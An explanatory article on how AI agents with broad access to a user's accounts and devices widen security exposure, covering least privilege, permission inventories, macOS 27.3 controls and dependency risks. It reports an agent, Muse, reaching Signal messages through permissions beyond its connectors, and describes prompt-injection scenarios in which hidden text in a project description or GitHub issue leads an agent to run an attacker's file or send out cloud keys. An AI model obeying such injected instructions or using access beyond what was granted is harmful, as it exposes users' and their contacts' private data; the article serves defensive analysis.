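# AI agents with access to a user's whole digital life: how one weak component exposes everything, and how to limit the damage

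## What an agent with broad access is, and how one weak part exposes the rest

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and uses tools to carry them out on a user's behalf. A tool is any function the model can call, such as one that searches a mailbox, opens a web page or makes a payment. A chatbot without tools only produces text, which a person decides how to use, whereas an agent can send an email itself and needs access to the user's mail account to do so. An agent that handles more kinds of tasks needs access to more accounts and files.

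Most developers assemble such a program from separately made components, such as libraries, a browser engine, plug-ins, system services and connectors (links to outside services, usually with a stored access token). So a program that can reach most of a person's private data may contain a lot of code that neither the user nor the developer has examined.

An assistant on one person's laptop and phone might have access to her email, messages, files, calendar, browser and a payment card. If she asks it to arrange dinner with two friends, it looks for a free evening in the calendar, searches for restaurants in the browser, messages the friends, pays a deposit with the card and saves the emailed confirmation. Each step is harmless, and each needs access to a different store of data.

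### How phones and computers keep apps apart

Phones separate apps by default. Android gives every app its own user ID and runs it in its own process, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the boundary between them. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, an app cannot read another app's data, or dial the phone without permission. On a properly configured device, an attacker generally has to break the Linux kernel to escape an app's sandbox. Later releases added more layers of protection, such as a filter that has limited which system functions an app may call since Android 8.0.

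The iPhone's design serves a similar purpose. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, every third-party app has its own home directory and can access information outside it only through services the system explicitly provides.

Laptops are less restrictive, because a traditional desktop program runs as the user and can open whatever the user can open. Apple has limited this access on the Mac. According to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*, an app needs the user's consent to open files in folders such as Documents, Desktop and Downloads, and the user must add it in the system settings before it can read the whole disk. Apps also need permission to use accessibility and automation functions, which let one program operate another, to keep them from bypassing the other protections. Screen recording and keystroke monitoring need separate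 permissions.

Keeping apps separate limits the damage a bug can do. A bug in a recipe app, for example, exposes only recipes. When the user sets up the assistant, her apps stay separate from one another, but she gives the assistant access to each of them. The restaurant's booking app still cannot read her mail, but the assistant can read her mail, calendar and messages, so a fault in the assistant can affect all of them.

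Giving one assistant access to all of a user's data raises the chance of losing everything far more than it raises the average loss, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose six separate apps each hold one kind of data, and an attacker has a 10% chance of taking over any one of them in a year, independently of the others. On average the attacker takes 0.6 stores of data a year, and the chance of losing all six is 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million. Now add an assistant that can reach all six stores and is exactly as hard to break into as each app. The average loss nearly doubles, to 6 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 1.14 stores, while the chance of losing all six in the same year rises to about one in ten. Real flaws are not independent, since apps share an operating system and many libraries, so one in a million is too low a starting figure, but the assistant still raises the chance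 of total loss far more than the average loss.

### Least privilege, ambient authority and the confused deputy

Security engineers describe this kind of exposure by its attack surface and its blast radius. The attack surface is every point where an attacker can put something into a system or take something out. For the assistant, that includes every incoming email, web page, calendar invitation and library update. The blast radius is everything an attacker can read, change or do after taking over a given component. The two can vary independently. For example, a small library that decodes calendar invitations adds the same entry point to the attack surface wherever it runs. Its blast radius is a single invitation if it runs alone with access to one invitation at a time, but may be the user's whole digital life if it runs inside the assistant's main process.

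The classic rule for limiting how far damage spreads dates from 1975. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They called this least privilege, and current usage adds that a program should give up access when it no longer needs it. Saltzer and Schroeder thought that no one knew how to build a system without flaws, and they offered least privilege mainly as a way to limit the damage from an accident or error. The rule also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

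Saltzer and Schroeder also advised against mechanisms that many users share and all depend on, because each one could let information pass between users. They called this principle least common mechanism. They were writing about many people on one time-sharing computer, whereas the assistant serves one person. The principle therefore applies only by analogy, but the analogy is a good one, with her separate accounts in place of separate users. Saltzer and Schroeder compared data that all has the same protection to diamonds in a single vault, where anyone with the combination can take any of the stones.

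Most operating systems make least privilege hard to practise because programs exercise authority they do not select, which Miller, Yee and Shapiro call ambient authority in *Capability Myths Demolished*. Their example is the Unix file system. A program asks to open a file without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under. That account usually represents a person, so every program she starts, and every library inside it, can act with her permissions. A decoder for calendar invitations has no use for her tax returns, but if it runs in an ordinary desktop process, it can open any file that the process can open.

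Ambient authority also lets people misuse a program that has no bug in the usual sense. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the standard example, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory and let it write files there because it had to record usage statistics. The compiler also let each user name a file for debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When one user entered the name of the billing file, the operating system let the compiler open it for writing, since the compiler had permission to write in that directory. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

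Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found that none worked. The compiler could not reject all file names in other directories, because users had good reasons to put output there. It also could not reject only the billing file, because the directory held other sensitive files and might later hold more. The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, but no way to specify which it was using for a given request. This made it a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own legitimate access for someone who lacks that access. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a file and grants access to it. A user without a token for the billing file then cannot direct the compiler to write to it.

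An agent is in the same position as the compiler, but with more at stake. It uses the access its user gave it while working on text that can come from anyone who emails her. If a stranger's message leads the agent to forward a bank statement, the mail system treats the request as valid because the agent has permission to send mail.

### Whittaker's argument

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the encrypted messenger Signal, applied this argument to consumer agents at the AI for Good summit in Geneva on 8 July 2025. Observer's *Signal Chief Meredith Whittaker Sounds Alarm On Agentic A.I.’s Privacy Threat* (2025) reported that her example was also a restaurant booking, which requires access to a calendar, a credit card, a browser, a contact list and messaging apps. Her argument, reconstructed from the conversational transcript in Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions,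 amplified risks* (2025), is that useful agents need access across apps, and that this access comes together in one place, which contains old libraries and system components that are not very secure. One point of entry therefore leads to much more sensitive data.

It is hard to dispute that useful agents need access to several apps for errands like the dinner, but that does not mean they need everything in each app. To book a table, the assistant has to know which evenings are free, make one payment and write to two people, none of which requires ten years of correspondence. Whittaker spoke of access to the whole calendar and all the messages, which may well be what products request. Applying least privilege can remove the access a product requests beyond what the task requires.

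An agent can concentrate access by holding permissions to many apps or by collecting copies of their data. Whittaker was describing the first when she said that agents operating at the level of the operating system and reaching into apps break the "blood-brain barrier" between the two. On the second, she warned at Geneva that a pool of data is a honeypot for attackers. A few months earlier, at the SXSW festival, she said that the agent would probably read the data unencrypted and almost certainly send it to a cloud server for processing, according to TechRadar's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says*. A designer can avoid one kind of concentration and still have the other, since an assistant with narrow permissions may keep long transcripts on a server, and one that stores nothing may be able to open everything.

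Her premise about "old libraries or old systems components" is empirical, but in the talk she named no library and gave no count. Some evidence supports the broader claim that the software around the model is insecure. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, cites a study that found 19 flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, across 11 frameworks. But frameworks for language models are fairly new, so the finding is better evidence that the software is insecure than that it is old. Age alone is weak evidence that a component is insecure. Android's app sandbox uses a decades-old Unix method of separating users, and the Android Open Source Project lists this among its merits. An old component is dangerous when people have found flaws in it and the product still includes the unrepaired version.

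Whittaker's conclusion that one entry point leads to everything else holds only if the weak component runs with the agent's full authority, a condition she left unstated. In a program with ambient authority, it normally does. If the developer has isolated the component, with no tokens and no network access, an attacker who breaks it gains very little. Her own position leaves room for this. When Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist* asked whether she objected to the whole endeavour or to how companies were building it, she answered that it was "an implementation concern". She has since used stronger words. In an interview for *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging* (Nolan, 2025), she called the integration of agents into operating systems a very dangerous "architectural decision", and architectural faults take much longer to fix than a careless release.

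### Does the agent have "root" access?

On Unix-like systems, root is the administrator's account, which can do anything on the machine. Whittaker told the Geneva audience that an agent needs "kind of Unix root level access", and Computer Weekly's *AI for Good* reported her claim that agents require root-level access. The report left out her clarification a minute later, when Cukier asked her to explain the term, that she was using it colloquially and that not all agents technically have root access. At Davos in January 2026, she described the access as "effectively root permissions" (Bloomberg, 2026).

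Most agents don't literally have administrator access. They run under the user's own account or as an app with extra permissions. For private data, this difference matters less than it might seem. A 2013 xkcd cartoon, transcribed in explain xkcd's *1200*, describes a laptop stolen while its owner is logged in. The thief can read her mail, take her money and impersonate her to her friends, but cannot install drivers without her permission. Restricting administrator access protects the machine, but nearly everything she would mind losing is in her user account.

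Every Android app has its own user ID, so an app without permissions can read very little outside its own directory. How much an agent can read on a phone therefore depends on the permissions the user has granted. Shivam's *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy* describes tests in which Meta's Muse agent could read Signal messages on Android through its access to notifications, and on a Mac through accessibility and screenshot permissions. The encryption remained intact in both cases.

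Root access still matters because an attacker who has it can read other people's accounts on the same computer, switch off security software and hide where an ordinary clean-up will not reach. If a vendor says its agent runs without administrator rights, the buyer can therefore expect some protection for the computer, but very little for their email.

### Three ways in

An attacker can gain the assistant's access through a flaw in a component, a malicious component, or text that steers the model.

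A flaw is a mistake in the software that an attacker can exploit. For example, a malformed image in an email might trigger a bug in the library that decodes images, letting the attacker's code run inside the assistant's process without involving the language model. Installing the library maker's fix, once it is published, solves the problem.

An attacker can compromise an agent without exploiting a coding mistake, by publishing a malicious plug-in or taking over an existing library that the developer or user then installs in good faith. Hardy also noticed that anyone who runs a program gives it authority, which makes Trojan horses possible. Dehghantanha gives the example of a calculator plug-in that waits for certain prompts and then acts with the agent's privileges. Updating quickly protects against known flaws, but it can also install malicious code of this kind.

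Prompt injection, in which an attacker's text steers the model, works even when every component is sound and up to date, because the agent uses its own legitimate access on the attacker's behalf. Dehghantanha's survey also counts insiders and hijacked outside services as adversaries. An insider may already have the access an attacker needs. A hijacked service mostly reaches the agent by the same routes as other attackers, for example by returning hostile text.

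Attackers can combine these routes. In one of Dehghantanha's scenarios, a user asks a coding assistant to find popular software projects and set one up on her computer. The attacker has added a line to a project's description telling any AI to download and run a certain file. The assistant reads the description, treats the line as part of its task and runs the file, so the attacker now has his own program on her computer.

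## Listing what the agent can reach

Most agents have a settings page that lists their connectors, but an agent can often reach much more than that page shows. In the tests of Meta's Muse mentioned earlier, which Reuters reported in November 2026, the agent read Signal messages without using a connector. A full list therefore also has to include system permissions, websites where the user is logged in, tokens that online accounts have issued, and passwords or keys stored in files.

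### How to make the list

The procedure starts from the places that grant access, because the agent's own account of its access may be wrong.

1. List every program that belongs to the agent. One product may include a desktop app, a phone app, a browser extension and a background helper, each with its own permissions.
2. On each device, look up the system permissions of each program. For a Mac, SecureMac's *CrashStealer, macOS 27 Betas, Privacy Risks, and the Rise of AI Agents* recommends checking Full Disk Access, Accessibility, Screen & System Audio Recording, Files & Folders and Automation, then Login Items & Extensions for background helpers. Android keeps notification access and accessibility services on settings pages of their own, apart from an app's ordinary permissions.
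3. Open each browser profile the agent can use and write down the sites that are still logged in.
4. Open the security page of each online account and write down which tokens the agent holds and what each one allows.
5. Search the files the agent can open for passwords, keys and recovery codes.
6. Test the list. Have a friend send a message containing an unusual word to an app with no connector, then ask the agent to find the word.

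Each entry should record what the agent can read, what it can change and which part of the user's task needs that access. It should also name the company that makes the program, since ownership can change while the permission stays. Pixel Envy's *Permissions Pollution* gives the example of Bartender, a Mac utility that needs permission to record the screen. In 2024 its developer sold it, without telling users, to a company they had never heard of, which then controlled an app that could see their screens.

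The test in step 6 is necessary because the Mac's settings can be wrong. When a user picks a file through an app's Open or Save window, macOS lifts the app's restriction on the protected folder that contains the file, but the settings don't show the change. According to an analysis quoted in *Privacy & Security Settings Don’t Show Intent-Based Access*, on Michael Tsai's blog, an app can therefore have unrestricted access to a folder that the settings show as blocked. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) also describes customers who added an app to the Full Disk Access list and then could not find it there.

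The app may also be unable to tell whether it has Full Disk Access. Developers used to check by trying to read the file where macOS stores privacy permissions. A developer reports in *Detecting Full Disk Access on macOS 27*, a post on Apple's forum, that macOS 27 blocks this read even for apps that have Full Disk Access. An agent that relies on the old check will wrongly report that it lacks access.

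A successful test proves that the agent can reach the data, but a failed test doesn't prove that it can't, because the model may have refused or may not have tried the route that works. An attacker who takes over the program can use its permissions directly, so a permission belongs on the list even if the agent has never used it.

### Interfaces that cross the boundary between apps

Some programs have to work across every app. A screen reader for a blind user must be able to read any window, a smartwatch app to copy notifications from the phone, and a video-call program to share the screen. Operating system makers built general interfaces for these purposes years before consumer agents appeared. The interfaces deliver content after an app has decrypted it for display, so neither the app's sandbox nor its encryption protects that content. An agent with permission to use these interfaces can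 read the content without exploiting a flaw, though flaws in the system code behind them are a further risk.

Notification access on Android lets an app read the text of other apps' notifications. That usually includes the sender's name and the beginning of a message, along with delivery notices, calendar reminders and any sign-in codes the phone does not mask. It doesn't let an agent read old conversations, but over several months the agent can collect a good deal of correspondence from notifications alone. The amount depends on each app's settings, and Signal, for instance, lets users keep message text out of notifications.

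Notification text can also remain on a device after the notification disappears. In April, Michael Tsai's blog (2026) collected reports about a court case in which the system had apparently stored Signal message text in a notification database because the defendant had left previews on. One contributor noted that macOS now restricts access to its notification database but still writes the text to disk. Security writer Bruce Schneier reported later that month that Apple had patched the vulnerability.

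Accessibility services give much wider access. On Android, such a service can read the text in other apps' windows, tap, type and scroll. It can open a messaging app, scroll back through years of conversation and send a reply. The Mac's accessibility functions similarly let one program read and operate another's windows.

Screen capture takes a picture of whatever is visible on the screen. It used to be an awkward way to extract information in bulk because someone had to look at the pictures, but a model that interprets images can read the text in them directly. Screen capture alone cannot open a closed window, but an agent that also has accessibility control can read almost anything its user could open.

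### The Muse tests

Muse had more than 10 million downloads between its launch in September 2026 and mid-November, according to Reuters. The news agency reviewed more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees about unwanted behaviour. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, although she said she had not given it access to other apps. A colleague replied that he had found that Muse had permission to read Android notifications by default.

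Reuters told staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, about her post and worked with them to reproduce the access. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on three kinds of device.

| Device | Result | Permission that supplied the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Android phone | Muse retrieved message text | Access to push notifications |
| Apple laptop | Muse retrieved message text | Accessibility and screenshot tools together |
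| iPhone | The system blocked the requests | None |

On the phone and the laptop, Muse bypassed Meta's connector tool and used permissions granted during its initial setup. The iPhone result is consistent with iOS's stricter separation of apps.

The tests show that the route exists, but not how often Muse uses it. Reuters did not report how many attempts the testers made, and the testers asked for the messages outright. The evidence for unprompted behaviour is the employee's post about a reminder she had not requested.

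Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions people explicitly grant. Google also said that users must deliberately grant access to notifications. The employee's surprise doesn't necessarily contradict either company, because a person can approve notification access in a setup screen without realising that it covers a messenger they chose for its encryption. But the colleague's report of a default setting is hard to reconcile with Roberts's account, and the published tests don't show which is right. Whittaker called the deployment "technologically reckless" and asked for a way to put apps off limits to agents.

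The Signal tests do not explain a different kind of complaint in the internal posts. During a chat about fishing weather, Muse gave one employee two bank balances, $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He said he had never discussed banking with Muse or given it a bank account, and feared the figures were someone else's. Roberts said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, meaning the model had made things up, and that Meta had already addressed them. Reuters could not establish whether the information was real. If Muse invented the balances, they are not evidence that it had access to any account. If they were another customer's, the fault was probably in Meta's own systems, and checking the employee's phone would not have revealed it.

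### Full Disk Access

The Mac has another broad permission, Full Disk Access, which applies to files. In 2018 Apple extended the Mac's consent system, Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), to data from Mail, Messages and Safari. According to TidBITS's *Mojave’s New Security and Privacy Protections Face Usability Challenges* (2018), an app had to ask separately for contacts, calendars or photos, but needed Full Disk Access for mail or messages. A user who wanted to share one kind of data covered by Full Disk Access therefore had to share all of them.

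*AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Full Disk Access also covers Time Machine backups and some administrative settings. Apple's support document, quoted in *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS* (Heer, 2026), adds photos, videos and data from other user accounts, and warns that an app can change, delete and export the data as well as read it. However, Full Disk Access does not override ordinary file permissions (*Permissions, privacy and TCC*, The Eclectic Light Company, 2025), so those permissions still affect how much of another account's data an app can open.

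Many apps have Full Disk Access without needing it. The same article notes that adding an app to the Full Disk Access list is usually the simplest way to fix a problem with one folder, and recommends reviewing the list periodically because such fixes accumulate. Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* reports that the desktop versions of the agents OpenClaw, Dots and Muse often encourage users to turn the setting on.

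### OpenAI's Messages plug-in and other people's data

On 20 August 2026, OpenAI announced a plug-in that lets ChatGPT search, summarise and send texts through Apple's Messages app on a Mac. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, users can approve each message or let ChatGPT send it automatically. Apple built no special interface for the plug-in, so it relies on existing Mac functions. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the user has to grant Accessibility, Full Disk Access and permission for AppleScript, Apple's language for sending commands from one program to another. The user therefore has to give access to nearly every file on the computer to use a feature for one app.

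OpenAI described several limits to Sataua. ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them, does not index the message history, and by default stores conversations on the Mac. If the user saves a conversation to the cloud, any message content in it is saved there too. The Freedom of the Press Foundation notes that OpenAI still processes conversations even when they are stored locally.

These limits depend on how OpenAI's software behaves, and macOS does not enforce them. An attacker who took control of the app could ignore them and use everything the permissions allow. The access list should therefore include "Full Disk Access" and "Accessibility", and everything they expose, even if the user only wanted help finding an old text.

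The people who wrote to her have no say. Paul Walsh, a security and privacy expert, told Sataua that his contacts would never know he had given a third party access to the app. He compared the plug-in to spyware. Dave Richardson, chief technology officer of the mobile security company Lookout, thought "spyware" was too strong a word because the feature is off until the user enables it, but he agreed that granting access removes many of the benefits of end-to-end encryption.

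The plug-in makes years of conversation searchable at once, while a screenshot shares one passage that somebody chose. The Freedom of the Press Foundation rightly observes that the other person in a conversation could always have taken a screenshot and stored it anywhere, so the question was always whether to trust them. But a careful contact might accept screenshots and still object strongly to the plug-in. She has no settings page that would show her either one, so only the agent's user can count her data in the list.

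### What macOS 27.3 changes

A dispute over Muse brought the issue to wider attention in September. Reuters' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* reports that Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, said Muse had read private messages on his Mac although he had not enabled Full Disk Access. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone replied that Muse cannot read Apple's Messages unless the user enables both Full Disk Access and the Messages connector. Heer thinks Aten must have turned the permission on. Stone's reply may describe how Muse copies the message database, but the later Signal test showed that Muse could read messages from another app's window without a connector. The same method would presumably work on Apple's Messages, but Reuters did not report trying it.

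On 2 October Apple announced it would require "very explicit user action" before an app could get Full Disk Access. It said some developers were exposing users' data without the users fully understanding this, and that this could also compromise the privacy of people those users communicate with. The controls arrived on 16 November in the second developer beta of macOS 27.3.

In macOS 27.2, a single setting called Device Control and Data Access let an app read and send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app (Hackett, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*). Version 27.3 splits this setting into Accessibility, for assistive technology, and System & App Protection Override, for other programs that control apps or automate tasks. Under the second setting, a user can let an agent operate Mail but not Messages. She can also make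 an app ask each time it needs access, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*. An indicator in the menu bar shows when one app is controlling another.

macOS still offers Full Disk Access, but the default choice is now specific folders. According to Tsai, a user who wants to grant everything must click a button labelled "Bypass System Protections", confirm each type of exposed data separately, turn on the access and enter her password. *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026) adds that the menu bar shows a persistent list of apps that have Full Disk Access, which makes part of step 2 much easier.

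Several gaps remain. According to Apple's developer notice, quoted by Tsai, permissions that users granted earlier stay in force, so an agent given full access in September keeps it after the user updates unless she changes the setting. Users cannot grant read-only access, and an app cannot tell macOS which folders it needs or find out which ones it has received. Makers of backup software and assistive technology can apply for an exemption that keeps the older approval process for new installations. An inventory based on the Full Disk Access list would also miss Apple's own assistant, Siri AI, which Viticci notes has comparable access without going through the same approval or appearing in the list.

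As of 1 December 2026, macOS 27.3 was still in beta and its details were still changing. Developers received the third beta on 30 November (AppleInsider, *Third developer betas of iOS 27.3, macOS 27.3 are out now*, 2026), and TuttoTech expected the finished version by mid-December (*Sono disponibili le Beta 3 “per lo sviluppo” di iOS 27.3*, 2026). According to TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica*, the public version of that beta removed some switches that had let testers turn off new privacy features, and made it easier to find apps that had recently asked for access.

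Reuters was premature in writing in November that Apple's update had "effectively closed" the route Muse used on the laptop. Most Macs did not yet have the update, permissions granted before the update still apply, and a user can still approve full control.

### Logged-in websites, account tokens and keys in files

When a user logs in, a website usually stores a small file called a cookie in her browser and accepts it on later visits as proof of who she is. An agent that operates her normal browser profile can therefore use every site where she is still logged in, without a password. A program that copies the cookies can often do the same from another computer, so permission to read her files also exposes her online accounts. Heer reports that Apple's new warning for Full Disk Access tells users an app may be able to "browse as you", including on bank and medical sites.

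macOS 27 does give some browser data more protection from apps without such permission. A developer quoted in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, on Michael Tsai's blog, found that the system had begun to block access to Firefox's profile folder from Terminal, the Mac's command-line program. The protection covers only a selected set of apps outside Apple's sandbox. For apps inside it, Apple's release notes, quoted in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, state that the system now denies access to another developer's app data by default instead of asking the user. Some banks and retailers also block agents, according to Reuters, but a user should not assume that hers do.

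Account tokens need a separate check because they don't depend on the device. When a user links her mail account, the mail service issues the agent's maker a token with one or more scopes, which define the operations the token allows. Google's mail service, for example, has separate scopes for reading and sending mail, and another that allows everything, including permanent deletion. Scopes usually restrict operations more than content, so a token for reading mail generally gives access to the entire mailbox. An agent that runs in the cloud, as Muse partly does, can use its token while the user's laptop is off. Deleting the app may leave the token valid until the user revokes it in her account, so step 4 starts there and not on the laptop.

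An agent that can read files containing passwords or keys can also reach the accounts they unlock, even if those accounts appear in no permission list. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer who uses the agent OpenClaw on a programming project. She asks it to summarise recent issues, which are reports that people post about a project on the code-hosting site GitHub. Instructions hidden in one issue tell the agent to read the file that holds her keys to Amazon's cloud service and send the contents to an attacker. The agent needs no extra permission because it runs with her access to files and the network, and the logs show only ordinary actions.

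People who don't write software leave similar material around, such as a scanned passport, recovery codes saved as a screenshot, or a password list exported while changing browsers. Each key or password found in step 5 should lead to a new entry for the account it opens, so a single file may add twenty entries to the list.

### The access table for the dinner assistant

Suppose the user who asked her assistant to arrange dinner has a Mac with macOS 27.2 and an Android phone, and approved every request during setup. Her settings page shows two connectors, for mail and calendar, but the procedure finds ten kinds of access. The details are invented, but each row follows from the mechanisms above.

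| Access | Where she finds it | What the assistant can read | What it can change | What the dinner requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar token | Calendar account's security page | All past and future events, with guests and notes | Any event | Free evenings in the next two weeks, and one new event |
| Mail token | Mail account's security page | The whole mailbox, including password-reset links | Send and delete any mail | One confirmation email |
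| Android notification access | Phone settings | Text in notifications from every app, including Signal | Dismiss notifications and use their reply buttons | Replies from two friends |
| Android accessibility service | Phone settings | Text on screen in most apps | Tap and type in most apps | Nothing, if it books on the laptop |
| Full Disk Access | Mac privacy settings | Nearly all files, including old messages, photos and backups | Change or delete those files | One folder for the confirmation |
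| Device Control and Data Access | Mac privacy settings | Any window, and every keystroke | Operate any app | One browser window and one messaging app |
| Logged-in browser profile | The browser itself | Her bank, health, shopping and social accounts | Whatever those sites allow without a new login | The restaurant's booking page |
| Saved payment card | Browser and assistant settings | Card details, or the last four digits | Make purchases up to the card's limit | One deposit |
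| Passwords and keys in files | A search of her folders | An exported password list in Downloads | Any account on that list without a second login check | Nothing |
| The assistant's own history | Assistant settings | Extracts from everything it has handled, including friends' messages | Its stored notes about her | The current conversation |

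## Finding the old software inside the agent

On an ordinary laptop, any library inside the assistant's program can use the access listed in the table above. The next step is to find out which libraries the program contains and which of them have known flaws.

### How a program inherits libraries

Suppose the dinner assistant has to read PDF menus, so its developer adds a PDF library. That library needs others to draw fonts, decode images and unpack compressed data, and each of those may need more. The library the developer picked is a direct dependency, and the ones that came with it are transitive dependencies. An installer fetches them all at once, normally without requiring the developer to approve each one.

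*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) traced these chains for applications on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and programs. Nearly half were seven levels deep, and the deepest had 15.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of every component in a program. It gives each component's name, version and supplier and, ideally, the component that brought it in. The two common formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. A developer can produce a useful SBOM as follows.

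1. Start from the lock file, which records the exact version of each library the installer chose. The developer's own list of direct dependencies often gives only a range of acceptable versions.
2. Scan the finished product as well. It may contain a browser engine or command-line programs that the lock file omits.
3. Add whatever arrives after installation, such as plug-ins and MCP servers (programs that offer tools or data to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol).
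4. Compare every version with a public database of vulnerabilities, such as OSV.dev, and note when each component last had a release.
5. Repeat the comparison regularly, because a component with no known flaws today may have one tomorrow.

A user of a closed-source product can ask its maker for the SBOM. She can also scan the installed files herself, but a scanner detects fewer components in a finished program than in its source code.

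Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, shows why step 2 matters. Many coding agents run it constantly. In November the Git project fixed six vulnerabilities (Newren, 2026, *Git security vulnerabilities announced*). One let a malicious repository, or project folder, run an attacker's code during a recursive clone, which downloads a project and the projects nested inside it. According to *Git fixes six vulnerabilities, including code execution during recursive clones* (Pogorelec, 2026), users also need to update any software that bundles its own copy of Git. Someone who updates only the Git on her laptop may still have an agent that runs an older bundled copy.

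### Three meanings of "old"

People use "old" for three conditions that call for different responses.

Software is outdated when its maker has released a newer version with fixes. The danger comes largely from publishing those fixes, because attackers can then study both the description of the flaw and the repair. The user or developer can remove the danger by updating.

An abandoned library may have no known flaws, perhaps because nobody is looking for them. But when someone finds one, no maintainer will release a fix, so the developer has to replace the library or take over its maintenance.

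Some code is decades old but still maintained, such as the Linux kernel. This month's version of a library first released in the 1990s may be in better condition than a copy of a two-year-old library that is four releases behind. An inventory should therefore record the installed version and the date of the latest release, and can ignore the year the project began.

Outdated versions appear to be the most common of the three problems. Ma and colleagues matched their libraries to 1,229 known flaws, of which 1,152 had a fixed version available. But the count probably understates the danger from abandoned libraries, because a flaw that nobody looks for never enters a database.

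### Does code become weaker with age?

Research on maintained code mostly finds the opposite. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) studied 15 releases of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, over seven and a half years. About 61% of the lines in the last release were older than the study period and had not changed during it. The rate at which people reported flaws in that original code fell slowly over the period, and half of the flaws examined in that code took at least 2.6 years to be found.

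Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated how long security flaws lasted in several large open-source projects before someone fixed them. The average was about four years, but it ranged from roughly two years in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, to seven in the encryption library OpenSSL. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, so a flaw has about the same chance of being fixed in the next year however long it has already survived.

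If flaw lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with an average of L years, and nobody adds new flaws, the share that remains after t years is e^(−t/L). With L = 4, about 29% remain after five years. Google engineers Vander Stoep and Rebert (2024) used this reasoning in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* to estimate that new code has 3.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code, or 7.4 times as many with the shorter lifetimes seen in Android and Chromium.

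Google had also tested the idea in practice. Android's developers left most of the old code in place and began writing new code in languages that prevent memory errors, which let a program read or write memory it should not touch. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. If the old code had been getting steadily more dangerous, leaving it in place should not have worked so well.

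All of this applies only to the maintained version of a library. A copy frozen inside an agent keeps every flaw it had when the developer froze it, so it can become more dangerous each year as researchers find and publish those flaws. Another product that started with the same code can get safer over the same period if its developer keeps the library updated.

New code can be weak too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024 and published an official MCP server for Git. The security firm Cyata soon found three flaws in the Git server, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws*. By combining that server with another that reads and writes files, Cyata could use prompt injection to run its own code. Anthropic fixed the flaws in December 2025, and nobody had reported attacks that used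 them.

### What AI bug-finding has changed

The lifetime studies count only flaws that somebody found, so a better search method could change their results. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published results from Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the model a program's source code in an isolated environment and asked it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies, each starting from a different file. Three of the flaws they described had gone unnoticed for a very long time.

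| Software | Stated age | What an attacker could do | Where the age comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 27 years | Crash a machine remotely | OpenBSD added the affected network feature in 1998 |
| FreeBSD, another Unix-like system | 17 years | Take full control of a server that shares files over a network | FreeBSD imported the code in 2008, according to a critic of Anthropic |
| FFmpeg, a library that decodes video | 16 years | Crash the program that opens a video | A 2010 rewrite turned a mistake from 2003 into a vulnerability |

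The FFmpeg flaw matters most to an agent's developer, because nearly every program that handles video relies on the library. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each part of the picture. The number 65,535 in that table means no slice owns the part yet. An attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, so one real slice has the same number as the empty entries. The decoder then treats a part that doesn't exist as real and writes outside its memory. Anthropic said automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without revealing the problem. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the FFmpeg project thanked the company for working patches. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to use the flaw for more than a crash.

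These results don't overturn the earlier research, because Anthropic did not compare flaws per line in old and new code. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on heavily audited projects written in languages prone to memory errors, where the easy bugs were already gone. The FFmpeg case fits Google's explanation, since the mistake was harmless until developers rewrote the code around it. But searching old code that people assumed someone had checked has become cheaper. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen further findings.

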